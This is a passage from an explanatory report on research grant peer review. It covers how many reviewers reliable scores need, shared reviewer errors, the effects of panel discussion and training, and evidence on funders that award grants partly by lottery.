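Such a study would have to be large. If 10% of conventional projects and 15% of novel ones became major successes, a funder would need nearly 700 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A cheaper option is to ask reviewers for separate estimates of a project's chance of success and the value of that success. Funders could then see whether reviewers give novel proposals low scores because they doubt the projects will succeed or because they don't give credit for the possible gain. Funders could also check the estimated chances against the results of the projects they funded. Carson and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running an experiment on funding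 rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. That experiment could compare rules directly, which surveys of scientists' preferences cannot do.

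## Do more reviewers or panel discussion make the judgment reliable?

Averaging more reviews makes a score more reliable if the reviewers' errors are independent. But telling strong proposals apart can take dozens of reviews per proposal, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the reviewers make. Discussion makes panel members agree with one another, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it brings their judgments closer to those of other panels reviewing the same work.

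### Averaging more reviews

The effect of extra reviewers follows from the model in which each score is the proposal's quality plus the reviewer's error. Suppose k reviewers score a proposal and the funder averages their scores. Every score contains the same quality, so averaging doesn't change the variance of quality. The errors partly cancel, and if they are independent, the variance of their average is var(error) / k. This gives

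reliability of the average = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error) / k)

Let r be the reliability of one review, and let the variance of a single score be 1. The variance of quality is then r and the variance of error is 1 − r. Substituting these and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

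In the experiment with 412 scientists, Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviews of an NIH proposal had a reliability of 0.2. Solving 3r / (1 + 2r) = 0.2 gives a reliability of r = 0.077 for one reviewer. Twelve reviewers would reach 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues consider a reasonable minimum for choosing grants, and 48 would reach 0.8. They estimated that ranking proposals by the significance of the research would take 17 reviewers, rather than 12, to reach 0.5.

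The number depends heavily on the starting point:

| Proposals compared | Reliability of one review | Reliability of three | Reviewers needed for 0.5 | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mostly strong NIH proposals | 0.08 | 0.20 | 12 | 48 |
| All applications, Austria | 0.26 | 0.51 | 3 | 12 |
| All applications, NIH | 0.34 | 0.61 | 2 | 8 |

Eight reviewers would therefore be enough to sort a full range of NIH applications well. The figure of 48 is for the harder task of choosing among the good ones.

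Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, reached much larger numbers by asking how many reviewers it would take to estimate a proposal's average score precisely. They assumed that reviewers' scores for a proposal have a standard deviation of 1 point on the scale NIH then used, which ran from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. They took that figure from undergraduates' ratings of ideas for short films. Under that assumption, estimating the average to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 1 / 0.1)², or 384 reviewers, while four reviewers can estimate it only to within about a point.

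This standard is stricter than a funder needs, because choosing wrongly between two proposals whose true scores differ by 0.1 points does little harm. The calculation is a better argument against treating such small differences as meaningful than for hiring hundreds of reviewers.

### What extra reviews cost

In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (2026), Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues surveyed applicants and reviewers at two UK research councils and found that a review took a median of five hours. Only 13% of the reviewers they contacted replied, but an older survey produced a similar estimate. In *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* (2010), the most common answer among 258 biomedical reviewers was four to six hours per proposal, including time in meetings.

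*Assessing health research grant applications* gives the workload of one health research funder, which in each round sent an average of 102 applications to outside reviewers and received 423 reviews. At five hours each, these reviews would take about 2,100 hours. Twelve reviews per application would take about 6,100 hours, and 48 would take about 24,500 hours, or nearly 15 years of full-time work.

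The funder could save some of this time by screening applications first. It later moved to a two-stage process and sought outside reviews only for the 50 or so applications that reached the second stage. Twelve reviews of each would take 3,000 hours, and the extra effort would go to the proposals that are hardest to tell apart.

Reviewers' time is also a small part of the total cost. Pollitt and colleagues put the average cost of an application at £24,445. Applicants' time makes up 89% of this and outside reviewers' time 7%. Tripling the number of reviews would add about £3,600, or 15%. Shorter applications would allow more reviewers to read each one, as Kaplan and colleagues point out, and would presumably also save applicants time.

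Finding enough good reviewers may be harder than paying for them. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* warns that a larger panel may do no better than a smaller, more expert one. Under the simple model, adding a fourth reviewer to a panel of three makes the average less accurate if the fourth reviewer's error variance is more than about 2.3 times that of each of the others. A funder could avoid this by giving weaker reviewers less weight, but would first have to identify them.

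### Mistakes that reviewers share

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are unrelated. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is

var(error) × (c + (1 − c) / k)

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, so the error variance of the average never falls below c times that of a single reviewer. If c is 0.25, nine reviewers are only as reliable as three whose errors are independent, and even an unlimited number would only match four.

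In the earlier example of shared error (variances of 1 for quality, 1 for shared error and 3 for individual error), c is 0.25. Adding reviewers then has these effects:

| Reviewers | Reliability estimated from agreement | True share of variance due to quality | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
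| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A funder could calculate only the first of these three measures. With 48 reviewers, the scores would look almost perfectly reliable, although half of their variance would still come from an error the reviewers share. Comparing reviewers with one another can't reveal this error, because it raises agreement just as quality does.

Reviewers can share an error because they trained in the same school of thought, admire the same laboratory or use the same shortcut, such as counting an applicant's publications. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds should make their errors less alike. They may then agree less, and a funder that looked only at agreement might wrongly conclude that its procedure had got worse.

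### Four panels and the same applications

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested whether discussion helps by setting up four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers. The applications came from a pool of 25 oncology proposals that the team later used to study individual reviewers. As at NIH, three assigned reviewers first scored each application, then the whole panel discussed the better-scoring half and gave final scores.

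The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| | Before discussion | After discussion, assigned reviewers | After discussion, whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Discussion brought the scores of members of the same panel much closer together, but agreement between panels ended at about zero. One application received a final score of 20 from one panel, 29 from another and 50 from a third, on NIH's scale from 10 (best) to 90. The fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss.

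Pier and colleagues' data are weak evidence for their conclusion that panels agreed less with each other after discussion than before. The pre-discussion figure of 0.231 covers all the applications, but the later figures cover only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications, agreement between panels was already about zero (−0.012) before discussion.

They also compared scores for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points on the nine-point scale (p = 0.051). But the comparison included only applications that at least two panels had initially scored well, which kept the initial gap small. If the panels that chose not to discuss these applications are included, the initial gap was already about 1.3 points, although adding panels also makes a wide gap more likely.

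It is safer to conclude that discussion produced agreement within panels without making their decisions more repeatable. Two larger comparisons support this. In a Finnish study cited by Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion left the correlation between the two committees' scores almost unchanged.

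Recordings of the mock panels suggest how members came to agree. The researchers found 71 moments when someone explained or challenged a score, including 15 challenges to another person's score. In one case, three reviewers had announced a 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to 5. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes, but four panels are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes.

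NIH's voting procedure adds to the pressure to agree. The assigned reviewers announce their scores, and other members are expected to stay within that range or tell the panel they are going outside it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. Twelve votes after a discussion therefore provide much less information than twelve separate reviews, and using k = 12 in the Spearman–Brown formula would overstate their reliability.

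Discussion can still affect who gets funded. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. If a funder supports 20% of proposals, moving 12% across the line, half in each direction, replaces 30% of the awards. Some of these changes may be improvements, for example when one member points out a flaw that the others missed, but agreement figures can't show how often this happens.

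### Training and clearer scales

Training has improved reviewers' use of a rating scale, but there is little evidence that it makes them agree about real proposals. Sattler and colleagues found that professors who watched an 11-minute video about NIH's scale matched short descriptions to the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who did not watch it. The reliability of the scores was 0.89 in the group that watched the video and 0.61 in the group that did not.

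The video raised both agreement and accuracy, but "accuracy" here only means knowing NIH's definitions. Experienced reviewers were no more accurate than novices, although they said they knew the scale better. Some explanation of the scale is therefore probably worthwhile, but the gain is likely to be small, because differences in how strict reviewers were explained little of the disagreement in the Norwegian records.

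Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tested a different kind of training on real proposals. They randomly assigned 42 reviewers at Norway's Foundation Dam to receive either reports comparing their own scores with the whole committee's or only general information about the committee's scores.

Individual feedback did not make reviewers' scores agree more than general feedback did. The average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points on a ten-point scale with individual feedback, and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. Across all the proposals, the reliability of three reviews rose from 0.33 to 0.43 between 2017 and 2018. The funder would have needed four or five reviewers per proposal instead of three to get the same improvement, according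 to the Spearman–Brown formula. But every reviewer in the trial received some kind of feedback, so the researchers could not tell whether the feedback helped or whether reviewers had gained experience.

Trials at journals have measured accuracy more directly. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *BMJ*. Reviewers who used a self-teaching package found more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement did not last, and a taught workshop produced no such improvement. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined this trial with three others, covering 616 reviewers in total. They found no overall effect of training on the quality of reviewers' reports, but results varied too much between trials to rule out a useful effect.

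Pier and colleagues suggest having every panel in a field score the same few standard applications, so that a funder could compare how strictly the panels score. This would help if some panels were harsher than others. One of their panels gave final scores averaging 38, while the other three averaged about 32, although the panels did not all discuss the same applications. Standard applications would not help when two equally strict panels disagree about a particular proposal.

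### Hiding names and dropping criteria

Hiding applicants' names can make scores more accurate while making reviewers agree less. In the example with shared error, suppose all of that error comes from the applicant's reputation and hiding the name removes it. The correlation between two reviewers' scores then falls from 0.40 to 0.25, but the correlation between a score and true quality rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

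The experiment with a Nobel laureate's paper shows that names can strongly influence reviewers, so hiding them removes at least one source of bias. But there is no good evidence that hiding names makes reviewers agree more. In the experiment with 412 scientists, reviewers saw invented names and agreed unusually little, and the combined journal studies found no detectable effect of hiding authors' names. Hiding an applicant's record could also make scores less accurate, because past work is some evidence of whether a team can carry out its plan.

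Using fewer criteria has a similar drawback if a funder drops the ones reviewers agree on. NIH's simplified framework no longer asks reviewers to score the applicant numerically, although the applicant criterion had the highest reliability in the 412-scientist experiment. Agreement might therefore fall, even if reviewers now pay more attention to the research. Fewer criteria would save reviewers some work, but low agreement on nearly every separate criterion suggests that the number of criteria is not the main problem.

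### Scoring separately before and after discussion

Structured elicitation is designed to keep the useful part of discussion while limiting the pressure to conform. Experts first make separate estimates, then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates in private. The organiser averages the revised estimates, so the group does not need to reach a consensus.

NIH's procedure has the same three steps, but the assigned reviewers announce their scores before and after the discussion. The mock panels therefore tested something close to structured elicitation without its main protection. Discussion raised agreement within each panel but not between panels, and nobody could measure accuracy because the true merit of the applications was unknown.

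*Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes another partial test, in a national funder's first round of awards. Scientists, patients and other interested groups reviewed the proposals in two phases, and the groups' scores appeared to agree more closely after discussion. Only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had been in the top 25 after the first phase. The patients and other non-scientists clearly influenced the ranking, but the funder had no comparison group and could not tell whether the new choices were better.

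If reviewers revised their scores privately, that would remove one known source of shared error, since reviewers in real grant competitions have changed their scores after seeing other people's. Reviewers could still influence one another through their arguments, which is useful if the arguments are sound. To measure how discussion affects accuracy, researchers could give several groups the same papers with planted errors, have only some of the groups discuss them, and count how many errors each group finds. Funders could at least keep the scores reviewers gave before discussion, because those are the closest they have to independent judgments.

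## Why do some funders draw lots, and what has it changed?

Some funders use a lottery, also called partial randomisation, to choose among proposals that reviewers have judged fundable or could not separate. They do this because extra reviews are expensive, discussion doesn't make panels' choices more repeatable, and small differences in score are poor predictors of which project will turn out better. Many applicants accept the idea, and a wider range of people have won grants at several funders that use it. The time savings seem to come more from short applications than from the draw, and nobody has yet shown whether lotteries lead to better or worse research.

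### The case for a draw

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery for NIH. Reviewers would decide only which applications were good enough to fund, and a computer would pick the winners from that pool. If NIH had money for 10% of applications, the pool might contain the top 20–30%. Applications in the pool that weren't picked would enter the next draw four months later without any rewriting. Reviewers would write critiques only for applications that missed the pool, and would no longer meet to argue about rankings.

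Fang and Casadevall argue that the present system is already "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They cite an Australian study in which 59% of funded grants could have missed out through random variation in scores. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports that only 9% of the study's 2,705 applications would have won funding whichever reviewers had scored them.

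Funders that draw lots mainly expect fairer decisions. When reviewers can't separate proposals on merit, factors other than merit settle the ranking. Suppose 20 equally good proposals compete for ten grants, half of them from famous universities. If reviewers score perfectly except for a tiny bonus for a famous name, the famous universities get all ten grants. A draw would give them five on average. Real scores are noisy, so the effect would be weaker, but a small bias matters most when proposals are close in quality. Fang and Casadevall cite a statistical analysis of 18,959 NIH applications, which estimated that reviewer bias affects about a quarter of funding decisions.

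The other argument is about wasted effort. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat grant applications as a contest in which researchers choose how much work to put into a proposal. More work improves the chance of winning but takes time away from research:

payoff = (scientific value + personal reward) × chance of funding − cost of writing

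The effort counted here excludes time that improves the research itself. The personal reward is whatever a researcher gains from a grant apart from the science, such as promotion or prestige.

A simplified version shows how the waste arises. Ten researchers have projects worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 unit of scientific progress. The funder ranks proposals perfectly, equally strong proposals take everyone the same work to write, and researchers gain nothing personally from winning. If there is one grant, the researcher with the 9-unit project would put up to 9 units of work into a proposal, so the researcher with the 10-unit project has to put in 9 to stay ahead. Science gains 10 units from the funded project but loses 9 to the work of writing the proposal.

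If the funder draws the winner from the best five proposals, each of the five has a one-in-five chance of a grant. The sixth researcher, whose project is worth 5, would then spend at most 1 unit to get into the draw, so each of the five qualifiers has to spend only 1.

| | Average value of a funded project | Work spent per grant | Net gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grant, best proposal wins | 10 | 9 | 1 |
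| Five grants, best five win | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| One grant, drawn from the best five | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The lottery funds a less valuable project on average but leaves science better off. The last two rows match because the model's net gain per grant depends on how many proposals qualify, not how many win. Personal rewards make contests worse. If a grant also brought its winner 2 units of prestige, the second-best researcher would spend up to 11 units to win it, and the contest for one grant would leave science with a net loss.

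Real contests are probably less wasteful than this, because noisy reviewing reduces the benefit of polishing a strong proposal. Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numerical examples on data, but they mention two real cases that fit the model. Australia's medical research funder halved the length of its application form, and researchers then spent more time on applications. Two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation began asking for short preliminary proposals, but this did not meaningfully reduce the total workload. Both cases suggest that applicants' effort depends more on the prize and the odds of winning than on the application form.

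### New Zealand draws from every proposal that passes

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to award research grants by lot, according to Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Since 2013 it has used a draw for its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 over two years for ideas too untested for its ordinary schemes. The grants made up about 2% of its spending when Liu and colleagues wrote. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) set out the current procedure:

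1. Applicants describe the project without naming themselves or their institution. Staff check that the application follows the formal rules.
2. Three members of a committee of about 12 read it separately online. Each decides whether the idea is potentially transformative, whether it is viable, and whether it is likely to advance Māori health. They do not score or rank applications.
3. The application enters the pool if a majority agrees that it meets all three criteria.
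4. Staff put the pool in random order and recommend grants from the top of the list until the money runs out.
5. The organisation's governing council makes the final decision.

The committee used to meet to discuss some of the applications its members disagreed on. It no longer does, and applicants no longer get feedback.

The draw has decided less than the scheme's reputation suggests. Liu and colleagues give the results for the first seven rounds:

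| Year | Applications | Declined by panel | Lost the draw | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

Panels of three people declined 78% of applications by anonymous vote, so most applicants never reached the draw. Of the applications that passed, 65% won a grant. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money to fund every application in the pool, so the draw made no difference.

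The scheme is still running. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) announced seven grants from the 2026 round. The scheme's future is less certain because the government plans to merge most of its research funders. *Research Funding New Zealand*, a page from the country's business and innovation ministry (MBIE), reports an in-principle decision that the new body will also award health research grants.

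### Switzerland draws only between close competitors

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots to break ties. It tried this from 2018 to 2020 in a fellowship scheme for young researchers going abroad, and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021. SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* describes how staff write the number of each tied proposal on a slip of paper and seal it in an opaque capsule. Someone then draws the capsules one by one from a clear bowl to produce a ranking. SNSF films the draw and tells the applicants concerned that lots decided the result. Switzerland's supreme court ruled in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible.

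Few proposals reach the draw. In March 2021, when SNSF first used lots for ordinary project grants in mathematics, science and engineering, they affected nine of 278 proposals.

A tie-breaker requires a rule for deciding which proposals are tied. Identical average scores are too narrow a test, since a gap of 0.1 points may also mean nothing. In 2022 SNSF introduced a statistical ranking for this purpose, according to the Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, explain the method, which starts from a model of each score:

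score = overall average + proposal quality + reviewer's strictness or generosity + error

A computer generates thousands of sets of proposal qualities that are consistent with the panel's scores, and ranks the proposals in each set. This shows how often each proposal comes first, second and so on. Its average position is called the expected rank, which can also be written as

expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

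Suppose four proposals compete for two grants, and the computer produces these results:

| Proposal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Expected rank | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 | 1 |
| B | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0% | 2.25 | 2–3 |
| C | 0% | 35% | 60% | 5% | 2.70 | 2–3 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 3.95 | 4 |

Proposal A has a 90% chance of being better than B, C has a 35% chance, and D has no chance. B's expected rank is 1 + 0.90 + 0.35 + 0, or 2.25. The 50% interval covers the middle half of a proposal's possible ranks.

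With two grants available, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the second-best proposal, 2.25. A gets a grant because its whole interval lies on the better side of the line, and D gets nothing because its whole interval lies on the worse side. The intervals of B and C both contain the line, so the funder draws lots between them for the second grant. An ordinary ranking would have given it to B, despite a 35% chance that C is better.

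Heyard and colleagues tried the method on the proposals that five fellowship panels had discussed in 2020. In medicine, 14 proposals competed for seven fellowships. Under the method, the panel would fund the top five, choose two of the next four by lot and reject the last five. The science and engineering panel would also choose two of four by lot, and the other three panels would need no draw. Across the five panels, lots would decide four of 32 fellowships.

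The size of the lottery is partly a policy choice. The researchers chose the 50% interval for political reasons, to keep the draws small; a wider interval would include more proposals.

They also simulated panels of ten reviewers and 50 proposals whose true order was known. The typical error in a proposal's rank was about 2.1 places with simple averages and 1.9 with their recommended version of the method. The improvement is small, but the method is mainly meant to show which differences are too uncertain to rely on. The method can't detect errors that reviewers share, so a prejudice common to the whole panel may keep a good proposal out of the draw.

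### Do applicants think lotteries are fair?

Liu and colleagues invited 325 Explorer Grant applicants from 2013 to 2019 to take a survey, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% found a random process acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not, while 40% favoured using lots for other kinds of grant and 37% opposed it. Several respondents said they would support wider use if the funder first awarded grants to the outstanding proposals.

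Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who knew their results, 78% of winners approved of the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panel had declined. Winners were also much more likely to reply. If respondents were typical of others with the same result, about 50% of all applicants from those years approved.

The 2019 applicants give a better idea of opinion on lotteries in principle, because they answered before hearing their results. About 74% of the 50 who replied were in favour. But they had chosen to enter a scheme with a lottery, so researchers in general may be less enthusiastic.

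Enthusiasm was also lower in a trial at the University of Leeds, which drew lots in an internal competition for projects to improve research culture. *Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, reports comments from 12 applicants. Seven said the lottery had not influenced their decision to apply, and three said it had put them off. One complained that a weaker proposal could win. Only one of the 12 grants in that round depended on the draw.

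### Who wins?

The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, used lots from 2017 in Experiment!, a programme for risky ideas. Its staff first shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymised proposals per round, according to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. A jury then picked the best 15 to 20 and decided which others were fundable. The foundation put all the fundable proposals, including the jury's favourites, into a lottery drum and drew as many as the jury had picked.

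Women submitted one in six successful proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards. Knoke attributes the change to age, since early-career researchers benefited from the draw and more of them are women. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, which reports a talk by the programme's director, adds that small fields also did better.

The two accounts differ on whether the applicants had changed. The director described their demographic profile as largely stable, while Knoke reports that more women took part in the last rounds. If more women were applying, their share of grants might have risen without a lottery. Comparing women's share of the jury's picks with their share of the drawn projects from the same rounds would give a clearer answer, but neither account gives these figures.

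The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, began a three-year trial of drawing lots for its small grants. Davies and Ingram summarise the results of the first two rounds. Winners came from a wider range of institutions, and the figure for successful applicants from ethnic minorities rose from 18% to 27%. Applications also rose by 32%. The lottery may have encouraged people to apply who had expected to lose, but if the number of grants stayed the same, each applicant's chance of winning fell by about a quarter.

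These before-and-after comparisons can't show how much of the change came from the draw. Anonymous review, new publicity and a different mix of applicants could all have contributed. The draw gives everyone in the pool the same chance, which removes bias from that step, but its effect on who gets funded depends on how biased the previous procedure was.

### How much work do lotteries save?

The lottery did not save most New Zealand applicants time. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 75% said it did not change how long they spent on their application, 16% said they spent less time and 5% said they spent more. The median estimate of time spent was ten days, for a six-page form.

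This is only weak evidence against Gross and Bergstrom's model, because the scheme's applicants still had to convince a panel that rejected most proposals, and those who passed had a 65% chance of winning. The model predicts large savings only when many more proposals qualify than the funder can support.

Drawing lots before review can save far more work than drawing them afterwards. Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education did this in 2023 and 2024 for Freiraum, a programme that funds new ideas in university teaching. Applicants first sent an outline of up to 1,500 characters, about one long paragraph. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines, found 5,792 eligible and drew 500 at random. Only those 500 applicants could write a full proposal. Of these, 461 did, and reviewers helped to choose 152 winners.

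*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that everyone's working time cost €4.2 million with the lottery. If applicants had sent full proposals straight to reviewers, it would have cost an estimated €13.1 million, more than a quarter of the €50 million available for grants. The lottery therefore cut the estimated cost by 68%, but the saving is mostly in applicants' time, so the foundation could not simply spend it on more grants.

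The estimate depends on surveys that fewer than a fifth of applicants answered, and on people's guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal without the draw. Some might have given up after hearing that only about 3% would win.

More importantly, much of the saving comes from asking for an outline first. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on an outline and 72 hours on a full proposal. At those rates, the outlines took about 65,000 hours and the full proposals 33,000. If two reviewers had spent 15 minutes each on every eligible outline, they would have added only about 2,900 hours, and the foundation could have invited the 500 best outlines instead of a random 500. Applicants would probably have worked harder on outlines that reviewers were going to judge, so the true saving would be smaller. Still, the lottery should be compared with a short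 first review, whose workload Luebber and colleagues did not estimate.

They also found that women's share of applicants rose from 41% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 2024, and their share of grants from 38% to about 47%. A short outline might well attract people with little spare time to write proposals. However, the 2022 round was first come, first served, which may have favoured people who could write a proposal quickly. The increase in women's share of grants was also only just statistically significant, in a test that could detect only an increase.

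About half of applicants preferred the lottery-first procedure and half preferred ordinary review. Although 84% favoured the lottery for its lighter workload, only about a quarter expected it to fund better proposals.

### Do lotteries support more novel research?

The best evidence on novelty comes from Austria, where the national science fund has offered grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for high-risk research through its 1000 Ideas programme since 2019. The fund's scientific board screens anonymised proposals, an international jury chooses the fundable ones, and a partly random procedure picks the winners. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis.

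Success in 1000 Ideas depended less on applicants' past citations than success in the fund's ordinary grants did, and more on measures of novelty and interdisciplinarity. Citations to the resulting work also varied more. About a quarter of winners said their project had failed to meet its original aims, which suggests the programme supports risky work.

Vingre attributes the change in who gets funded to the lottery, but the evidence doesn't support this well, because 1000 Ideas also differs from ordinary grants in size, criteria, anonymity and probably applicants. A fair draw could remove a penalty on novelty at the final step, but it can't favor novel proposals, because every proposal in the pool has the same chance. Any preference for novelty must come from the criteria, the reviewers or the applicants.

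A lottery could also encourage researchers to propose bolder ideas. In interviews, Austrian researchers said they felt more comfortable proposing speculative work in the lottery scheme than in ordinary competitions. In New Zealand, however, 69% of respondents said the lottery had not affected how they approached their application. Both schemes ask for risky ideas, so any extra effect of the draw would be hard to detect.

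### Is the research any better or worse?

The Volkswagen Foundation made the most direct comparison, because its jury and its lottery chose projects from the same shortlists. Knoke reports that about 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and that the numbers of patents and articles did not differ. DORA reports similar effects on later funding and careers.

This suggests that the jury's favourites were not dramatically better than the other fundable proposals. But the programme made only 183 grants, including those from before the lottery. Even if all 183 had been split evenly between the two groups, the true publication rates could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points. Whether a project published anything is also a crude measure of success for a programme meant to find rare breakthroughs. Both accounts rely largely on the foundation's own staff and the evaluators it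 hired.

New Zealand's draw allowed a randomised test of a different question, whether winning the draw affects researchers' later papers and citations. HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford, summarises a study that followed 88 researchers, whose proposals had all passed the panel, for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won the draw published 5% fewer papers than those who lost, and received 6% more citations. The uncertainty was large, and the true effect on papers could plausibly be anything from a 33% fall to a 39% rise.

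This experiment measures how winning a grant affects a researcher, not whether lots choose better projects than a panel would. It is inconclusive even about that effect, since an Explorer Grant is small and researchers who lost the draw may have found other money. But the design is useful, because comparing winners and losers in ordinary competitions can't easily separate the effect of the money from the quality of the winners.

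### Accountability, feedback and the entry threshold

Critics say that a funder should be able to justify its choices, and that a random number doesn't justify them. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, see this mainly as a political problem, because government agencies are reluctant to admit that peer review can't reliably rank applications. A draw is in some ways easier to check than a panel's judgment, since SNSF's film shows exactly how the winner was chosen, but nobody can retrace the reasoning behind a score of 3 instead of 4.

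This holds only if the funder accepts the result of the draw. The Leeds team planned to repeat theirs if the winners came disproportionately from a privileged group. A repeat would have made applicants' chances unequal and required someone to judge which results were acceptable. A funder that wants a balanced list could instead announce in advance how many places it will draw from each group. New Zealand's governing council could also override the draw, since it makes the final decision and takes government priorities into account.

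Weak feedback is a more practical problem. An applicant who loses the draw at least learns that the proposal was good enough and can submit it again. Applicants rejected by the panel need advice more, and in New Zealand they now get none. This is because the review is brief, not because of the lottery. As Fang and Casadevall suggested, a funder could use some of the time it saves to write comments on proposals that don't make the lottery pool.

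The most serious of these objections is that panels may be biased in choosing which proposals enter the draw. Suppose 100 men and 100 women submit equally good proposals, and a biased panel passes 30 of the men's and 20 of the women's. A fair draw among these 50 will still give men 60% of the grants on average. New Zealand's panels decline more than three quarters of applications, so most of the opportunity for bias comes before the draw.

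Anonymising proposals reduces this risk, although several New Zealand respondents doubted that anonymity works in such a small country. A yes-or-no threshold also gives reviewers a new way to influence the result. One Leeds reviewer noticed that each proposal allowed into the draw reduced the chances of the others. A reviewer could therefore help a favourite proposal by failing its rivals.

### What does a funder lose by not choosing?

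Panels have some ability to pick work that will succeed, so a lottery selects less of it. The newest evidence is Wang's study of 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Wang supposed that the conference could accept a few more papers each year, and compared ways of choosing them by how often the chosen papers were later cited. Taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery at every number of extra places tested.

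The study was mainly a test of golden tickets, which let one reviewer secure funding for a proposal. Choosing papers that had one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery when the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted that year. Ranking by average score did better by 7.75 citation percentile points.

This is good evidence against drawing lots among all rejected papers, but funders rarely do that. Wang notes that they usually draw from proposals that have already passed a quality threshold, which differ less in quality and so are harder to separate by score. The study also concerns finished papers, and later citations were traceable for only about 70% of eligible papers.

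The loss from drawing lots depends mainly on how much the proposals in the pool vary in quality. In the earlier example of range restriction, screening reduced the variance of quality from 1 to 0.25, while the variance of reviewer error stayed at 4. If a funder had three reviews of each remaining proposal and could afford to fund half the proposals, choosing by average score instead of by lot would raise the winners' average quality by only about 0.16 of the standard deviation in quality among all the original applications. A funder might reasonably give that up for a faster or fairer process.

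Drawing lots before any review lowers the quality of the winners much more. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and three reviews have a reliability of 0.61, as they do across the full range of NIH applications. If reviewers chose the best 152 of 5,792 proposals, the winners would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the typical applicant. If they chose 152 from a random 500, the average would be about 0.9, so the lottery would halve the benefit of selection. This probably overstates the loss, because reviewers are worse at separating the very best proposals than the model assumes, but 91% of the eligible ideas, including most of the best ones, never reached a reviewer.

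Krach, one of the study's researchers, acknowledges in Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) that "genius ideas" might be lost. Luebber replies that there is little evidence that other systems are better at finding them. Luebber and colleagues could not assess the quality of the proposals themselves. Reviewers said the quality roughly matched their expectations, but they saw no proposals from an ordinary competition for comparison.

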